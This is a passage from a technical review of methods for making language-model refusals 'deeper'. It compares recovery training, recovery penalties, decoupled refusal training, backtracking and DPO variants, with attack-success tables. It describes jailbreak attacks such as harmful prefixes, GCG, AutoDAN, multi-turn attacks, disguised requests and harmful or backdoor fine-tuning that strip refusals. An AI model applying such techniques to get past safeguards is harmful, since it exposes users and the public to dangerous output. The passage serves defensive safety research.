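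The target probabilities matter more, because copying a shallowly aligned reference hinders recovery. Suppose a developer used safety token regularization while trying to teach recovery. Raising the probability of "I" from 1% to 90% through its own logit alone requires increasing that logit by 6.8. At $\lambda=1$, the squared penalty at that position is about 46, while the standard loss falls by only 4.5. Training could avoid some of the penalty by lowering other tokens' logits, but the constraint would still hinder recovery.

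A constraint on refusal words at every position can be worse for deepening refusal than a constraint on the first five tokens. It resists change on the tokens the model needs to recover, while the position rule leaves later tokens nearly unconstrained. Bach and Tran acknowledge the general limitation that their method ties the fine-tuned model to the safety behaviour of the original.

A different reference can remove this obstacle. SafeSteer adds the refusal direction to its teacher at every token, so the teacher may favour refusal even after a harmful prefix. But the student learns only from answers it writes itself, and an aligned model rarely starts a harmful one, so it rarely trains on harmful prefixes. The on-policy training in Qin and colleagues' method has the same problem, and because its teacher is unsteered, the teacher may also continue any harmful text the student has begun.

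MOSA avoids the inherited target because its refusals come from a fixed set of sentences, and its reward applies mid-answer whether or not the model would have refused there. Its KL penalty still keeps the model close to the original, but the reward pushes it away from the original.

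## Does training on recovery make refusal deeper?

Training on recovery makes refusal deeper. A model trained to refuse after harmful prefixes does this far more often than it did before. The protection weakens when the prefix is longer than those in training, or when harmful text appears elsewhere in the answer. It also does little to stop someone from removing the refusals by fine-tuning the model on harmful data.

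### How recovery examples work

A recovery example consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. The answer might start with "Step 1: Gather" and switch a few words later to "I cannot fulfill your request". Qi and colleagues point out that such text isn't coherent, so developers have to construct it deliberately.

The team started from 256 harmful instructions, none of which appeared in their test sets. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals. A copy of the same model, with its safeguards removed by fine-tuning, wrote the harmful answers. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize

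$$L(\theta)=-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

with $\alpha=0.2$. The harmful prefix $h_{\le k}$ is only part of what the model reads, so training doesn't make the model more likely to write it. Half of the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal and keeps the model practising refusal at the first token. Otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100.

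The second term trains the model to keep answering harmless requests as it did before. It uses harmless instructions $x'$ from the Alpaca dataset, with answers $y'$ that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat generated.

This was a small amount of training. Each update used 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, and ten passes through the safety data took 160 updates. Those updates included about 1,280 refusals after a harmful prefix.

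### What recovery training protected against

Qi and colleagues attacked the model by supplying harmful prefixes, searching for adversarial character strings, and sampling under varied settings. For the sampling attack, they counted only the most harmful answer to each request.

| Attack | ASR before recovery training | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prefix of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prefix of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
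| Harmful prefix of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Harmful prefix of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Character string, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Character string, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Recovery training almost eliminated the weakness to harmful prefixes of up to 40 tokens. The test prefixes came from a different model than the training prefixes, so the improvement wasn't limited to one model's wording. But every tested length fell within the training range of 1 to 100 tokens, so these results don't show whether the improvement extends to prefixes longer than those used in training.

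The character-string attack remained the most effective, probably because its search runs against the trained model and can look for strings that suppress recovery as well as the opening refusal. The reported figures also average only the three most successful of ten searches, so they are close to a worst case.

The training made the model only slightly less useful in general. Its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5% on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

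Half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, so part of the improvement could have come from the extra training on these. This was not the main explanation for the improvement against harmful prefixes, because Lyu and colleagues found that training on ordinary refusals to the same requests left the model highly vulnerable. Neither team ran this comparison for the other two attacks.

Qi and colleagues trained a finished chat model on recovery examples because Meta hasn't published the model's original training data. They call this setup suboptimal and expect the examples to work better as part of the original safety training.

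### Fine-tuning can still remove the refusals

The same team then fine-tuned the recovery-trained model on harmful and harmless data, both with the standard loss and with the tight constraint on the first five tokens. Only the constrained runs in the table below include a learning-rate warmup. All tests used ordinary requests without a harmful prefix.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model, standard loss | Recovery-trained model, standard loss | Original model, constrained | Recovery-trained model, constrained |
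|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

With the standard loss, recovery training prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. It protected much less against deliberate attacks, since fine-tuning on harmful examples still produced an attack success rate of 55.2%.

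Adding the constraint to the recovery-trained model, even without a warmup, cut the ASR after fine-tuning on harmful examples from 55.2% to 9.4%. Qi and colleagues report that combining the two techniques didn't give consistently better results, which is true when the combination is compared with the constraint alone. The combination did better on identity shifting and harmless data but slightly worse on harmful examples and the backdoor, and the last two differences are small enough to be chance.

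Without a warmup, recovery training added more to the constraint's protection. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the ASR was 29.1% for the constrained original model and 9.4% for the constrained recovery-trained model. After identity shifting, the figures were 69.6% and 28.8%. With the backdoor attack, recovery training again raised the ASR, from 9.7% to 16.4%.

The team did not supply a harmful prefix after this fine-tuning, so the experiments don't show whether the ability to recover survives it. Because the constraint is so weak after the fifth token, a model could lose that ability and still refuse at the start.

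### A penalty for failing to recover

Young approaches recovery from the theory. If later tokens can't change the harm score, the usual objective gives the model no reason to learn recovery, so Young adds a term that does. Let $R$ be a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry" and "I", and let $\pi_\theta(R\mid x,y_{<t})$ be the total probability that the model gives them as its next token. The new objective is

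$$H_{\text{deep}}(\theta)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\text{Harm}(y)]+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-\pi_\theta(R\mid x,y_{<t})\big)+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The middle term penalizes the model for failing to recover. It averages over harmful text from a separate source $Q$, so the model trains on positions it would rarely reach on its own. $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the discount $\gamma \le 1$ lets the penalty weaken at later positions in the answer.

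At a single prefix beyond the harm horizon, the harm score is constant and only two terms matter. Write $b=\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ for the strength of the recovery penalty at that position. (Young calls this $\beta$, but it pushes the model away from the base model, whereas the constraint strength $\beta_t$ holds it to a reference.) The best next-token distribution minimizes

$$b\,\big(1-P(R)\big)+D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

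The solution multiplies the base model's probability of every recovery token by $e^{b}$ and rescales the distribution so that it adds up to one. If the base model recovers with probability $p_0$, the best model recovers with probability

$$P^*(R)=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+b\Big)$$

The penalty therefore adds $b$ to the log-odds of recovery. The KL cost of the change is

$$b\,P^*(R)-\log\big(1-p_0+p_0e^{b}\big)$$

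Take a base model that recovers 1% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 99. A penalty of 5 multiplies the odds by $e^5\approx148$, which makes them about 3 to 2, and the probability of recovery rises to 0.60. The KL cost is $5\times0.60-\log 2.47$, or about 2.1 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when one uses natural logarithms.)

An ordinary harm score with $\lambda=5$ produces the same 60% if recovery lowers the score from 1 to 0. The new penalty encourages recovery when recovering doesn't lower the score. When the score can still change, the effects of the score and the penalty combine. They can also conflict, for instance if an incoherent refusal would raise the expected harm.

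The figure of 2.1 nats applies only when the model is already at that prefix. In the full objective, the recovery term averages over text from $Q$, while the KL term averages over the model's own answers. Young notes that $b$ should therefore be multiplied by how much more common the prefix is in $Q$ than in those answers. If it is ten times as common, a penalty of 5 acts like a penalty of 50, and the best model recovers almost every time. An aligned model rarely begins a harmful answer, so this factor could be very large.

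### The base model must have some chance of recovering

The penalty only multiplies the base model's probability of recovering, so it would have no effect if that probability were zero. In practice the probability is never exactly zero, but it can be tiny deep inside a harmful answer. The next table applies Young's formulas to several starting points.

| Base model's chance of recovery | Penalty needed for 50% recovery | Penalty needed for 90% recovery | KL cost at 90% recovery |
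|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.8 nats |
| 1% | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 nats |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 11.4 | 8.0 nats |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 16.0 | 12.1 nats |

The required penalty grows by only 2.3 for each tenfold drop in the base probability, but a fixed penalty quickly becomes too weak as that probability falls. At a strength of 5, a model with a base probability of one in a million recovers only 0.015% of the time.

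Young proves a guarantee for any length of prefix when $\gamma=1$, provided the base model's chance of recovery never falls below a fixed minimum. This condition is doubtful for long prefixes. A base model probably becomes less likely to break off a harmful answer the longer it runs, and an attacker can choose a prefix that makes recovery especially unlikely.

A discount makes recovery less likely at later tokens. With $\mu=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a model that starts with a 1% chance of recovering does so about 60% of the time at the first token, 18% at the fiftieth and 6% at the hundredth. The rate drops below half after the ninth token. Doubling $\mu$ would delay that drop by about 69 tokens.

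One response to the problem is to change the base model. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular safety reflections to the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Before any fine-tuning, the ASR on the JB-Completions test was 9.89% for an ordinary base model, 2.92% for one trained this way, and 1.01% for one trained with a variant of the method. These results fit the idea that pretraining can raise the base rate of safe behaviour, although ASR doesn't measure how likely the model is to recover at a given point.

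Young presents the penalty as a theoretical basis for recovery examples. The two have the same aim, but the penalty gives a much weaker training signal when recovery is unlikely. Let $p$ be the current probability of recovery, and suppose training can adjust its log-odds directly. The gradient from Young's penalty has size $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 when $p$ is 1% and about one millionth when $p$ is one in a million. The gradient from the log loss on a recovery example has size $1-p$, which is close to its maximum of 1 in both cases.

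The log loss also changes the best solution. If the base model recovers one time in a million, the best model under Young's objective, with a strength of 5, would recover 0.015% of the time. Replacing $1-p$ with $-\log p$, while keeping the same strength and KL term, would raise that to 38%. Qi and colleagues used the log loss without a KL penalty, so nothing in their objective favoured the base model's low rate of recovery.

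Young acknowledges that, with any such training, a real network may not be able to learn recovery from every possible harmful prefix, and that stopping in the middle of an answer may sometimes be worse than finishing it with the missing context.

### Practising refusal at every token

A recovery example teaches the model to turn back at one point in a harmful answer. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, train on every point at once. Their method, decoupled refusal training, minimizes

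$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{<k})\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\log\pi_\theta(\text{“sorry”}\mid x,h_{<t})\Big]$$

The left term is an ordinary recovery example with a prefix of random length, from nothing to the whole harmful answer. The right term trains the model to write "sorry" after each token of the harmful answer. As in Qi and colleagues' design, the harmful tokens add nothing to the loss.

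A harmful answer of 200 tokens provides 200 training examples of switching to a refusal instead of one. The model can learn from all of them in a single pass, because a transformer computes its predictions for every position at once. These examples teach only the word "sorry", so the model learns how to continue after it from the full recovery examples.

Besides supplied prefixes, the team was concerned with requests that may hide their purpose. At the first token, the model can judge only the request. If someone disguises a harmful request as a programming task, the danger may become apparent only as the model writes its answer. Existing models seldom refuse at that stage. In 800 answers to disguised or manipulated requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used refusal words within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice.

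Yuan and colleagues trained their models on 3,000 harmful instructions and 60,000 harmless examples. The table gives the average human-judged ASR over six attacks and the average score on tests of mathematics, knowledge and general instructions. "Before" means the same base model after ordinary safety training for the first two models, and Meta's official chat model for the third.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
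|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8×7B | 77.1% | 12.6% | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70.6% | 8.8% | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.9% | 2.2% | 89.3 | 87.0 |

(The Mistral averages come from the paper's results for the individual attacks. Its text gives 79.1% and 8.7% instead, which don't match those results.)

The team also compared decoupled refusal training with training on Qi-style recovery examples, using Llama-3-70B. An attack that presents the request as plain text to continue succeeded 25.0% of the time after training on recovery examples and 4.0% after decoupled refusal training. When requests were disguised as code, the success rate was 21.5% for decoupled refusal training and at least 73.0% for every competing method.

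This is good evidence that recovery examples alone don't teach a model to notice every kind of danger partway through an answer. The training at every token probably accounts for much of the difference, although the two methods may also have used prefixes of different lengths. A fifth of the disguised requests still succeeded, as did 24.0% of requests that a second language model repeatedly rewrote to get around the refusal.

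### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Recovery examples always put the harmful text at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues asked whether a model trained on these examples also recovers when harmful text interrupts a refusal partway through. They designed a training method for this case.

For each harmful request, their method takes a refusal and cuts it off at 32 random points. After each cut it adds the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. It then scores how dangerous each of the resulting partial answers $\tau$ is for the current model:

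$$\Phi(\tau)=\frac{1}{T_o}\log\pi_\theta(\text{next }T_o\text{ harmful tokens}\mid\tau)-\max_{r'}\frac{1}{|r'|}\log\pi_\theta(r'\mid\tau)$$

The score is high when the model assigns high probability to the rest of the harmful answer and low probability to a new refusal. For the refusal $r'$, the method tries four stock phrases, such as "I apologize, but I cannot", and uses the most likely one. It picks the partial answer with the highest score and trains the model to write the full refusal from there. As the model improves, the highest-scoring partial answer changes, so training keeps targeting the model's current weak points.

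The comparison model was trained on recovery examples with a 50-token harmful prefix. Both methods mixed in an equal number of harmless Alpaca examples. Each cell below gives the ASR for 25 tokens of harmful text, then for 100 tokens.

| Model | Training | Harmful text inside a refusal | Harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Recovery examples | 18.4% / 34.3% | 3.8% / 20.9% |
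| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Insertions | 2.7% / 5.9% | 6.5% / 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Recovery examples | 18.3% / 35.3% | 1.3% / 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Insertions | 1.9% / 10.4% | 1.6% / 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Recovery examples | 13.2% / 24.8% | 7.1% / 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Insertions | 0.3% / 6.6% | 13.8% / 29.2% |

Recovery examples also helped against insertions, since the ASR for Llama-2 had been 77% to 86% after training on ordinary refusals. Training on insertions helped far more against them, but it gave no general advantage when the harmful text came first, and on Gemma it was 5 to 7 points worse than recovery examples at every length. What the models learned therefore depended partly on the kind of text they were trained on.

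Recovery training also worked less well on prefixes longer than those used in training. For Llama-3.1 with recovery examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.2% after a 50-token prefix, the length used in training, and 20.6% after 75 tokens. The fixed training length may have caused some of this increase, and the random lengths that Qi and colleagues used might reduce it. Even so, a low ASR within the trained range doesn't guarantee a low ASR outside it.

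Lyu and colleagues also tried four common attacks that change only the request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, training on insertions cut the ASR of the strongest attack from 34.5% to 2.5%. The other three had ASRs of at most 7.5% before training and at most 1.0% after. The test didn't include a model trained on recovery examples, so it doesn't show whether insertions work better than recovery examples against such attacks. The experiments also don't compare the worst of the 32 cuts with a random one, which would show whether the search is worth its extra computation. The paper reports no capability scores.

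For the results in the table, the team again looked only for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. This could make both methods look more effective than they are, because a model might refuse and then go back to the harmful answer. Insertions work because models can switch from refusing to complying, so a single refusal phrase is weak evidence that the rest of the answer is safe.

### Deleting the harmful text

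All of these methods leave the harmful prefix in the answer. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed backtracking, which removes it. They add a reset token to the model's vocabulary and train the model on examples that contain the beginning of an unsafe answer, then the reset token, then a safe answer. When the deployed model produces the token, the software running the model discards the part of the answer that came before it.

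Backtracking suits a company that controls what its users see. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can keep the discarded text or block the reset token. Even a company has to delay showing each answer, or a user could read the harmful part before the reset arrives.

To backtrack, the model still has to recognize partway through an answer that something has gone wrong, so backtracking needs the same kind of practice as recovery. In Young's framework, the reset token is a recovery token to which the base model gives almost no probability, because it never occurred in pretraining. A penalty that multiplies existing probabilities would barely change that probability, so training has to supply examples. The token has the advantage of being used only to signal a reset, while words like "I" and "Sorry" also appear in harmless sentences and in harmful answers.

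### How should one measure depth?

Qi and colleagues treat the higher KL divergence at later tokens after recovery training as a sign that refusal is deeper. They also tested the model's behaviour, and those tests are stronger evidence.

Young warns that high KL at late positions doesn't show recovery, because it may be a side effect of training on the first tokens. Young therefore proposes directly measuring the probability of recovery tokens after harmful prefixes of several lengths. A model is then recoverable to depth $T$ if this probability stays above some threshold at every position up to $T$, for nearly all prefixes from $Q$.

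KL divergence can be a very misleading measure of how much training deepens refusal. Suppose that partway through a harmful answer, the base model has a 1% probability of starting a refusal. Otherwise, it begins the next step in plain type nine times out of ten and in bold type the rest of the time. If training swaps the frequencies of the two styles and leaves recovery at 1%, the KL divergence is 1.74 nats. If training instead raises recovery from 1% to 10% and keeps the balance between the styles, the divergence is 0.14 nats. By this measure, the formatting change is twelve times as deep, even though it does nothing for safety. The example is plausible because Bach and colleagues found that many of the tokens whose probabilities differed most between a base and a chat model were punctuation and formatting.

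Low KL is more informative, because a divergence near zero rules out a large change in recovery at that token. Raising recovery from 1% to 60% at a given prefix requires a divergence of at least 2.1 nats there, regardless of the training method. Young's exact solution reaches this minimum because it leaves the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged.

An almost flat curve of KL by position doesn't rule out a large change in behaviour over the whole answer, because the model gets another chance to recover at every token. If it recovers with a probability of 1% at each token, it has a 33% chance of doing so within 40 tokens. At 5% per token, the chance is 87%, yet the increase from 1% to 5% adds only 0.04 nats of KL at each position.

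By the same arithmetic, Young's measure, the probability of recovering at the next token, can be low even when the model will probably refuse soon. It can also be misleadingly high, because a harmful answer may contain the word "I" for reasons other than refusing. Sampling full continuations and judging them avoids both problems, and also shows how much harmful text appears before the refusal and whether the refusal lasts. But detecting rare failures this way takes many samples, and the results depend on the judge.

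*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) shows how to make the direct measurement less dependent on single words. It adds up the probabilities of 22 complete refusal openings for each request. In five models, harmful fine-tuning reduced this total from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and the paper's defence brought it back to 0.34–0.77. These figures apply to the start of the answer, so they measure how well refusal survives fine-tuning. Computing the same total after harmful prefixes of 5, 50 and 500 tokens, for a base model and its trained versions, would show directly how much recovery each stage of training had added and how quickly it faded as the prefix grew.

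## What do token-level preference objectives add?

Token-level preference objectives have so far added little to what recovery training achieves. The best evidence comes from W-DOOR, which combines recovery examples with token weights. Supervised training on the recovery examples accounts for more than 90% of W-DOOR's improvement against harmful prefixes. Other methods change how direct preference optimization (DPO) treats individual tokens, but their developers tested them only on ordinary prompts.

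### Why DPO can stop before the model refuses

DPO compares a refusal $r$ with a harmful answer $h$ to the same request. As before, $s(y)$ is the log of how much more likely training has made an answer than it was under the reference model. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta[s(h)-s(r)]\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x)\big]$$

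Each update pushes the refusal's probability up and the harmful answer's down, scaling both pushes by the same weight, $\sigma(\beta[s(h)-s(r)])$. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap $s(r)-s(h)$ grows. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, object that the weight depends only on this gap, so it can approach zero while the refusal is still unlikely.

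Suppose that after a harmful prefix, the reference model refuses 0.1% of the time. It gives 50% to the harmful continuation in the training data and 49.9% to everything else, mostly other harmful wordings. DPO then raises the refusal to 1%, ten times its reference probability, and cuts the harmful continuation to 0.005%, a ten-thousandth of its reference probability. At $\beta=0.5$, the value Zhao and colleagues used, DPO's weight on this pair's gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.003. Training on the pair has almost stopped, yet the model still refuses only 1% of the time. Under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the gradient on the refusal would still be at 99% of its maximum, because it depends on the refusal's own probability.

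A smaller $\beta$ delays the problem. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight in this example is still 0.24. But the gap adds up over all the tokens in an answer, so it can grow very large. If DPO lowers the probability of every token in a 200-token harmful answer by a quarter, the weight falls to 0.003 even at $\beta=0.1$, and even if the refusal's probability stays the same. DPO can widen the gap more by lowering the harmful answer's log-probability, which has no lower limit, than by raising the refusal's, which can't rise above zero.

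In the example, nearly all the probability that the harmful continuation lost went to answers outside the training pair. Zhao and colleagues separately object that DPO doesn't directly penalize such answers and that an update can make them more likely as a side effect. Their analysis treats each answer as a single choice with its own logit, whereas real answers share tokens and model weights, so it shows how DPO can fail but not how often it does.

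Their measurements suggest that it does fail in practice. After a harmful prefix, the DPO-trained model gave the refusal tokens in the training data a lower average log-probability than the original model did. That average was much higher for the models trained with SFT on recovery examples. DPO changed the model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens, while SFT on recovery examples spread the changes more evenly.

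*Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models fine-tuned for a new task. Its DPO-based baseline became steadily more harmful as the supplied harmful prefix grew longer.

### Separating refusal from unlearning

Zhao and colleagues split DPO's two jobs into separate terms. Their method, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), minimizes

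$$L_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,s(h)\big)\Big]$$

The left term is the recovery training that Qi and colleagues used. The right term is negative preference optimization (NPO), an existing method for making a model less likely to produce unwanted text. NPO needs only the harmful answer and the reference model.

NPO lowers the probability of the harmful answer with a weight of $2\sigma(\beta s(h))$, which starts at 1 and falls toward zero as the answer becomes less likely. At $\beta=0.5$, the weight is 0.02 once the answer is a ten-thousandth as likely as under the reference model. This fading is useful for the harmful answer. Gradient ascent, the simplest way to unlearn an answer, raises the training loss on it with a weight that doesn't fade, and when Zhao and colleagues tried it, the models lost much of their general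 ability. DOOR therefore keeps the fading weight for the harmful answer and removes it for the refusal.

They also claim that DOOR slightly lowers the logits of all possible answers, which should help against attacks unlike those in the training data. But their derivation omits the factor of 2 that appears in the loss. With that factor restored, the effect is absent at the start of training and grows only as the harmful answer becomes less likely.

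The team trained the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which already refuse many harmful requests. The reference model is therefore an aligned model, although the paper sometimes calls it the base model. The training set contained 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless Alpaca examples. The aligned model generated the refusals, and a jailbroken copy generated the harmful answers.

### Giving refusal tokens different weights

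W-DOOR, the weighted version, multiplies the loss on each refusal token by

$$w_t=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(r_t\mid x,h_{<k},r_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_t\mid x,h_{<k},r_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ is a separate copy of the model already trained with DPO, and $\tau=5$ in the main experiments. (Zhao and colleagues write the token weight as $\beta_t$, but it doesn't hold the model to a reference.) Tokens that DPO made more likely count more, on the assumption that they are important for refusing.

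For example, a refusal might begin "I cannot provide". If, after a harmful prefix and the word "I", the reference model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.02 and the DPO model gives it 0.64, the ratio is 32 and the weight is $32^{1/5}=2$. If both models give "provide" a probability of 0.5 after "cannot", its weight is 1. For a model that starts as a copy of the reference, the weighting initially doubles the gradient on the logit of "cannot" from 0.98 to 1.96 and leaves the one for "provide" at 0.5.

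These weights are mild. With $\tau=1$, "cannot" would have a weight of 32. With $\tau=5$, a token needs a ratio of 100,000 to reach a weight of 10, and a token with a reference probability of 0.001 can't exceed a weight of 4. The unweighted loss already concentrates on unlikely tokens, as the gradients of 0.98 and 0.5 show, so the weights only strengthen that emphasis.

DPO is an odd source for the weights, because it made refusal tokens less likely on average after a harmful prefix. If the DPO model used for the weights has the same fault, then many weights are below 1 and W-DOOR works largely by giving unimportant tokens less weight. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation of the results, suggesting that some words in a refusal also occur in harmful answers, so learning those words less strongly interferes less with unlearning.

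The weights picked out words such as "cannot" when the training examples contained harmful prefixes, although with some noise. Without such prefixes, they mostly missed the words that express the refusal. The exact formula seems to matter little, since resistance to harmful prefixes wasn't sensitive to varying $\tau$, replacing the reference in the ratio with a jailbroken model, or using a sigmoid instead of the power.

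The published W-DOOR loss also applies NPO to each harmful token separately, whereas DOOR applies it to the harmful answer as a whole. Suppose training has lowered the probability of every token in a 200-token harmful answer by 5%. At $\beta=0.5$, the weight on unlearning is then 0.01 for the whole answer but 0.99 for each token on its own, so unlearning would continue much longer in W-DOOR. Zhao and colleagues found that W-DOOR suppressed harmful text better at later positions and attributed this to the refusal weights. If their experiments followed the published loss, the change to NPO could explain the result equally well.

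### How much did the token weights contribute?

Zhao and colleagues supplied harmful prefixes of 3 to 25 tokens and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. They also tested two automated attacks. GCG searches for strings of odd characters, and AutoDAN searches for readable jailbreak prompts. In a multi-turn attack, the user leads up to the harmful request over as many as ten turns. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking a model to choose the most plausible ending to a passage. Each cell gives the result for Llama-3-8B, then for Gemma-2-2B.

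| Test | Original model | SFT on recovery examples | DPO | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, harmful prefixes | 54.7% / 34.6% | 7.1% / 1.0% | 21.0% / 6.0% | 5.5% / 0.9% | 3.4% / 0.5% |
| ASR, GCG | 30.7% / 19.0% | 14.3% / 15.6% | 13.3% / 14.8% | 9.3% / 10.6% | 9.3% / 10.3% |
| ASR, AutoDAN | 19.8% / 9.8% | 13.6% / 2.0% | 13.8% / 4.8% | 9.5% / 1.5% | 8.8% / 2.0% |
| ASR, multi-turn | 52.1% / 55.4% | 51.1% / 50.5% | 52.1% / 44.6% | 48.9% / 52.5% | 44.7% / 34.7% |
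| HellaSwag accuracy | 57.7% / 53.6% | 56.4% / 51.3% | 56.4% / 47.8% | 56.5% / 50.4% | 57.3% / 50.7% |
| XSTest refusal rate | 40.9% / 42.2% | 39.6% / 40.0% | 45.6% / 43.8% | 40.7% / 40.7% | 44.0% / 44.0% |

SFT on recovery examples is the right baseline for judging the token weights, since it uses neither unlearning nor weights. On Llama, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) after harmful prefixes by 47.6 points. Adding unlearning lowered ASR by another 1.6 points, and weighting the tokens lowered it by a further 2.1. SFT thus accounts for 93% of the total reduction on Llama and 99% on Gemma.

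The weighted version still cut Llama's remaining ASR by more than a third, from 5.5% to 3.4%. But chance could explain part of a difference this size, and the change to NPO may also have contributed.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the training data matters. They trained models with and without harmful prefixes under the same objective, and the ones trained with prefixes resisted prefix attacks far better. DPO gained less from the prefixes than SFT did, as the paper's criticism of DPO's gradient would predict. The longest test prefix had 25 tokens, so none of these results shows how the methods compare deep inside a harmful answer.

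Adding unlearning to recovery training helped more against GCG, lowering the ASR by 5 points on both models. The weighted version lowered it by another 0.3 points on Gemma but brought no further improvement on Llama.

The main evidence for W-DOOR comes from the multi-turn attack. On Gemma, the attack success rate was 34.7% with W-DOOR, compared with 52.5% with DOOR. Zhao and colleagues speculate that the weights encourage refusal after longer stretches of harmful text. But on Llama the difference was only 4.2 points, or four conversations out of 94.

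The attacks may have been easier to resist than a determined attacker's. GCG and AutoDAN searched for prompts that worked on the original model, and the team reused those prompts on every trained version instead of searching again. The multi-turn conversations also contained replies from the original model.

In Zhao and colleagues' own results, representation rerouting is a clear exception to their conclusion that resistance to harmful prefixes is a reliable guide to resistance in general. This defence, which changes a model's internal activity when it processes harmful content, left Llama with an ASR of 33.8% after harmful prefixes but had the lowest ASR on the other three attacks: 4.5% on GCG, 0% on AutoDAN and 21.3% on multi-turn conversations. Part of this advantage may come from its training data, which resembled the requests in the GCG and AutoDAN tests. SFT and DPO also performed about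 equally against GCG, although SFT was far better after prefixes.

### Did the weights preserve ordinary abilities?

On Llama, W-DOOR lost 0.4 points of accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, while the other three methods lost 1.2 or 1.3. On Gemma it lost 2.9 points, slightly more than SFT on recovery examples did. Zhao and colleagues say W-DOOR preserved capabilities better than the other methods, citing charts for HellaSwag and MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. They give no exact figures for MMLU, and the HellaSwag results for Gemma don't support the claim.

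The results on XSTest, which measures needless refusals, are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues describe their test set as 350 safe prompts. But some of the refusal rates, including 39.6% and 40.7%, can't come from 350 prompts, while all of them fit 450, the size of the full XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. If the team used all 450, a perfect model would refuse 44.4% of them.

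The reported rates therefore probably include both proper and needless refusals. W-DOOR's 44.0% could mean that it refuses more harmless requests than the original model, as Zhao and colleagues suspect, or that it refuses more of the unsafe ones. Curiously, DOOR and W-DOOR have identical rates on two models.

### Limiting KL along the rejected answer

In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) aimed to keep answers varied and were not concerned with refusals. When they trained a model to write positive film reviews, they found that DPO moved it away from the reference model much faster on rejected answers than on preferred ones. Their method, TDPO, adds a term that counteracts this.

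The term comes from repeating DPO's derivation token by token. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ cancels in ordinary DPO, but at the level of tokens it depends on the text so far, which differs between the two answers. Zeng and colleagues remove it by subtracting an average over possible next tokens at each position, and this leaves a KL divergence behind. Let

$$K(y)=\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

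The improved version of their loss, TDPO2, is then

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(\beta[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]-\alpha\beta\,[K(y_l)-K(y_w)]\Big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training treats $K(y_w)$ as a constant, because an earlier version without this rule encouraged the model to drift along preferred answers. The new term therefore penalizes change in either direction at every position in the rejected answer. In most experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5.

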